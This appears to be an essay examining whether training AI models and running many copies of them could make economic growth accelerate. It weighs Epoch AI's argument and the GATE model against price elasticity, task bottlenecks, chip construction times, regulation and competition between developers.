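The effects of the two causes add together. In an economy where everything grows at one steady rate, research contributes 0.32 to the sum of exponents, and accumulable capital and labour contribute 1. Extra training makes AI labour more productive, and since labour's exponent is 0.7, it contributes 0.7 · c. With c between 0.65 and 1, the total is very roughly 1.8 to 2, compared with 1.32 from the review alone. The sum stays above 1 even if research contributes nothing, so someone who thinks new ideas will soon become very hard to find could still expect growth to accelerate, at least until more training stops helping.

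Copying is also less vulnerable than research to an objection that Trammell (2026) raises in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles the output of chips, but a second laboratory that runs the same experiments as the first discovers little that is new. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and that growth could settle at a higher but steady rate if the tools for dividing up research improve too slowly. The chip economy gets its extra copies from factories, but the problem still partly applies because parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. Adding chips therefore isn't enough to fit ever more training into ever shorter periods.

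Other growth models also support the feedback through output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes when the feedback through research and the feedback through output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Forethought considers the loops separately and estimates a chance of about 80% that chip production alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, compared with about 50% for better software alone. The loop in the essay is closest to chip production, which is one of the stronger cases.

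### How much labour AI has to replace

All of this depends on AI doing work that people do now. The essay assumes AI advanced enough to manufacture chips, which in practice includes building the factories, running the power stations and mining the materials. The 2023 review assumes AI that can substitute for people across most or all of the economy, and even on that assumption it concludes that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

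Full replacement isn't strictly necessary in the chip economy. Suppose making chips also takes a fixed number of people, with an exponent of h for human labour and 1 − h for everything AI contributes. Acceleration then requires

(1 − h) · (1 + c) > 1

h can be anything below 0.5 when c = 1, and below about 0.39 when c = 0.65. But in this formula, extra AI can make up for scarce people without limit. If some step can't go any faster without more people, output can't rise above what the available people can handle, whatever the value of c.

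Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran Epoch AI's GATE model, which allows for some tasks holding back others. Annual growth could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, and it exceeded 30% once AI had automated between 50% and 70% of tasks. They don't take the timing literally, and they called the default run's 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 extremely unlikely. That run also put optimal AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025 alone, and they couldn't fully explain why real investors were spending so much less.

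## Whether more copies mean proportionally more output

If c is high enough, growth in the chip economy can accelerate even when doubling the number of copies yields well under twice the output. But that economy has one product and no customers. Real AI companies sell services and buy chips with the proceeds, so their growth also depends on what buyers will pay for the output.

### Falling prices

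Early in Epoch AI's essay, Erdil and Besiroglu say they will later discuss how rising AI output may lower prices and reduce the gains, but they never do.

The missing step is short. Suppose every 1% cut in price makes customers buy ε% more. (Economists call ε the price elasticity of demand.) A company that sells a quantity Q then earns revenue in proportion to

Q^(1 − 1/ε)

With c = 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples Q. If ε is 2, revenue only doubles, so the increasing returns have vanished. If ε is 1, revenue doesn't change at all. For revenue to more than double, the condition is

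ε > (1 + c)/c

which means above 2 at c = 1, and above about 2.5 at c = 0.65. That is very responsive demand. On Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell described a typical product as passing through a hump. While it is new, each price cut brings in so many buyers that total spending on it rises. Later people have nearly enough of it, as with food, and further cuts shrink its share of spending.

In the April 2025 podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked both authors who would consume the extra output. Besiroglu replied that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people happily spend millions. Both expected most of the expansion to come from new kinds of product, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. This is a good answer for the economy as a whole, since people who save money on one thing can spend it on another. But it doesn't help a company selling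 more of the same service, and it depends on someone inventing the new products.

Falling prices also do less harm if chips get cheaper too, because a company with flat revenue can buy twice as many chips at half the price. But so far, AI services have become cheaper much faster than hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of computing ever fell.

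### Copies that repeat each other's work

Even before anything is sold, output can grow more slowly than the number of copies if they all work on the same problem. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of solving it, ten copies have a 65% chance and twenty have an 88% chance, so doubling the copies raises expected output by only 35%. Copies of one model probably do worse than this, because they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Giving each copy a different problem avoids this, so the premise depends on a large supply of separate problems.

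Trammell said on Epoch AI's podcast that more engineers can speed up an assembly line, but that there is a limit to what any number of them can do in five minutes. He also saw some reason for optimism because large teams struggle partly when each member understands only a small part of the project, and a bigger neural network could hold more of it at once.

Pay for long hours gives a rough idea of how much it is worth to have one person do the work instead of splitting it. Trammell says that in jobs such as investment banking, someone who works 80 hours a week earns more than twice as much as someone who works 40, but not more than four times as much. So having one person do the work has some value, but most of the gain comes from the extra hours. In the essay's terms, any gain from a bigger mind comes from training, so it would raise c and wouldn't support the claim about copies.

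Trammell accepts that replication works for a whole economy, where ten times as many people with the same tastes would make about ten times as much. But those people would also want ten times as much, whereas copies of a model add no demand of their own, so the question of prices comes up again.

### Tasks that only people can do

Imagine a firm of ten people whose projects each take nine days of design work and one day of on-site inspection, so together they finish one project a day. Suppose AI can then do the design instantly and at almost no cost, but can't do inspections. If the firm keeps one inspector and the other nine employees leave, it still finishes one project a day. Running a thousand more copies of the AI wouldn't increase output, because the inspector can only inspect one project a day.

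Erdil replied to Patel that the other nine workers would move to the work AI can't do rather than sit idle, and that wages there would rise. In the example, all ten become inspectors and the firm finishes ten projects a day. Output still has a ceiling, beyond which extra copies add nothing, but a tenfold rise equals almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. Erdil complained that economists often answer a claim about growth rates with an argument about levels, for instance by asking how much better a haircut could get. He has a point, although growth does eventually stop if the level can't rise any further.

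He and Besiroglu also want critics to say which tasks AI will fail to automate, and to give numbers for those tasks' share of output and for how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. The usual measure of this last effect is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks are useless without each other and rises as they become easier to swap.

Epoch AI's own GATE model allows a calculation. Its default setting, which Potlogea and Ho report, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of all tasks and does them in unlimited quantity. From the equations in *GATE*, the economy's effective labour can then grow by at most these multiples:

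| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

Output would rise by less than this until machines and buildings caught up. Still, the table largely supports Erdil. Growth could be enormous even with bottlenecks this strong, but mainly once AI can do most of the work. If AI can do only 30% of it, even infinitely many copies can't triple the labour supply.

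Erdil was less convincing when he said that one unautomated sector would still allow a lot of growth if it is a small part of the economy, because the sector's share won't stay small. Inspection grows from a tenth of the firm's work to all of it. This is Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to absorb a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Trammell argued on Epoch AI's podcast that something like it could persist even after full automation, because spending would keep shifting to the newest and most complicated goods, which are still hard to make. Measured growth might then look modest for a while even as the world changed dramatically, but he thought it would be strange if the effect kept growth near today's rate indefinitely.

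Patel also raised the O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, output is the product of many inputs, so one failure can ruin everything. Besiroglu answered that this is a fairly mild bottleneck, because if one input is stuck above zero, increasing the others still raises output without limit. He is right, which is why the elasticity matters so much. It is 1 when inputs are multiplied together and zero in the inspectors example.

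A harder problem is that work doesn't always divide into separate tasks. Pamela Mishkin gave Trammell an example. She was planning to explain an argument to him in an email and then on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A forecaster who counted tasks would conclude that AI had automated half the job and doubled her productivity, when the real gain was zero. If many jobs are like this, growth will come later and more suddenly than such a forecaster would expect, once AI can do the whole job.

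### The $30,000 chip

Besiroglu told Patel that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the 2023 review's figure for a human brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's, it could do work that pays $50,000 to $100,000 a year in the United States and earn back its price within a year. He concluded that the economy could double in about a year, and that people who object that there will be bottlenecks should say whether they think doubling would take two years or five.

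Taken literally, the figures imply that the stock of chips would double in two and a half to five months if all the income from a chip went into buying more. A doubling time of a year allows for some spending on electricity, cooling and buildings.

Chips also spend much of their time waiting, but they can run day and night. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, delivering about 10^25 FLOP a day in total. That is about a quarter of a brain's computation per chip. Running day and night, each chip would therefore do the equivalent of about 2,100 hours of human work a year, which is close to one full-time job. The waiting and the longer hours roughly cancel, so one chip per worker is about right.

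The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters more, as it did in the 2023 review. If the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, a chip earns only $5,000 to $10,000 a year. At the 30% annual depreciation used in GATE, it loses $9,000 of its value in the first year, so the stock of chips would shrink or barely grow.

Falling wages are a smaller worry at first. Erdil puts labour's exponent in output at about 0.6, so doubling the total workforce while other capital stays fixed would cut wages by about a quarter. Wages would fall from $50,000 to the $9,000 that covers depreciation only after about six such doublings.

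This calculation leaves out the time it takes to build chip factories. A business that earns back its costs in months can't double in months if a new chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, as *GATE* reports. Chip supply has still grown surprisingly fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. But investors have paid for much of that growth, and some of it was possible because AI started with a small share of chip production. Erdil pointed out in the interview that most of the capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, was still going to products such as phones. Growth from taking over that capacity has to end once AI is using all of it.

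The calculation implies that people would want to buy a very large number of chips if AI could fully replace a worker. How soon they could get them depends on the pace of construction.

### Regulation

Erdil told Patel that regulation seemed the strongest argument against explosive growth. The world has managed to coordinate against human cloning, although countries compete with each other and would find a technology as valuable as AI hard to give up. He thought similar coordination was less likely for AI because it is more useful than cloning and matters more for national security. Even so, he wouldn't call it unreasonable to put a 10% to 20% chance on global rules that slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth.

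Much weaker rules could also create a bottleneck. *GATE* mentions laws that might reserve the work of lawyers and judges for people. Under such a law, those professions would limit output as the inspectors do, however much the models improved.

### What happens in a fuller model

GATE includes many of these complications in one simulation. Copies add up within a task, because the number of AI workers on it equals the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount each worker needs. Total output doesn't add up the same way across tasks, because slow progress on some tasks limits the gains from others. Training can replace inference at an exchange rate between 1 and 2, but only on tasks that are still hard for the current model. The increasing returns from copying therefore end on one task after another, while AI becomes able to do new ones.

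The simulation also makes fast expansion expensive, because the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of investment. Chips depreciate by about 30% a year. The simulation also caps computation at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year because of the heat that computers give off, but reaching that cap would take about seven quadrillion H100s, so it won't matter soon.

Growth is still very high. The launch announcement for *GATE* gives rates of 6% to 60% a year during the period of automation, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, and warns against treating the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho then added three more assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of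 tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

These results don't isolate the effect of copying, because GATE would also produce fast growth just by letting the supply of labour expand with investment. The model leaves out prices and wages, so the gap in the essay remains. All of its timing depends on a guess about how much training compute would automate every task, and on a line drawn from that guess back to the present. On Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell called that line "totally made up". Ho, who was interviewing him, largely agreed and asked what else they could do.

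Trammell nevertheless thinks growth ten times today's rate is more likely than not within five decades.

### How many copies the chips can run

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 7 million "digital workers" in October 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate combines two methods, both based on the roughly 19 trillion tokens GPT-5 was generating each day. The first divides that total by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour day, at about 380 words a minute, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks, where GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million.

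Besiroglu divided by the computing power of a brain and got about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller, but 7 million is 70 times 100,000.) These workers can do only the tasks the model can already do, so they can't replace 7 million employees. The world's workforce is also over a hundred times larger than 7 million.

A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. This estimate covers the whole industry and counts agents running at the same moment, so it doesn't measure growth since 2025. It does show that the number of copies depends heavily on which model is being copied.

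In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had risen 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of running instances could grow 25-fold a year. With capacity growing 4.6-fold, the cost of running each instance would also have to fall more than fivefold every year to reach that rate. That is plausible for a fixed level of ability, given the 13-fold annual fall in cost. But users tend to move on to better models that need more computation, which leaves less of the saving for running more copies.

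### Training again and again

"Train once" describes a single model, but developers keep training new ones. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was used to run models for users. The rest went to training and experiments. Trammell observed that AI companies have little protection from each other. When one spends heavily on a better model, a competitor soon releases one that is better still, and customers switch.

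Suppose a developer has B units of computing power a year, and each model lasts τ years before a new one replaces it. If every model starts from scratch, its training compute is proportional to B · τ, and yearly output is proportional to

B · (B · τ)^c

If τ stays the same, doubling B multiplies output by 2^(1+c), as in the essay. But if doubling spending across the industry makes models obsolete twice as fast, τ halves, so training per model doesn't grow and output only doubles. Reusing old models to train new ones would reduce this effect, but competition between developers lowers output further. With c = 1, ten equal companies that each train their own model together get a tenth of the output they would get by pooling their training and sharing the result.

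Doubling the world's chips brings increasing returns only if the largest training runs grow too. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

### Capacity and useful work

None of the capacity figures measure what the copies accomplish. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Running more copies doesn't fix that unless someone can easily pick out the good results. In a survey Epoch AI published in August 2026, however, one in five US workers said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. People are already delegating parts of jobs to AI, even if it can't do most whole jobs.

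On Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell suggested a more direct measurement for the chip economy. It traces a dollar spent on a product back through every supplier and counts how much goes to wages and how much to the owners of capital. If none of it went to wages, the product could be made without people. For semiconductors, the split is about half and half and has hardly changed, though the official figures come out only every five years and are always out of date.
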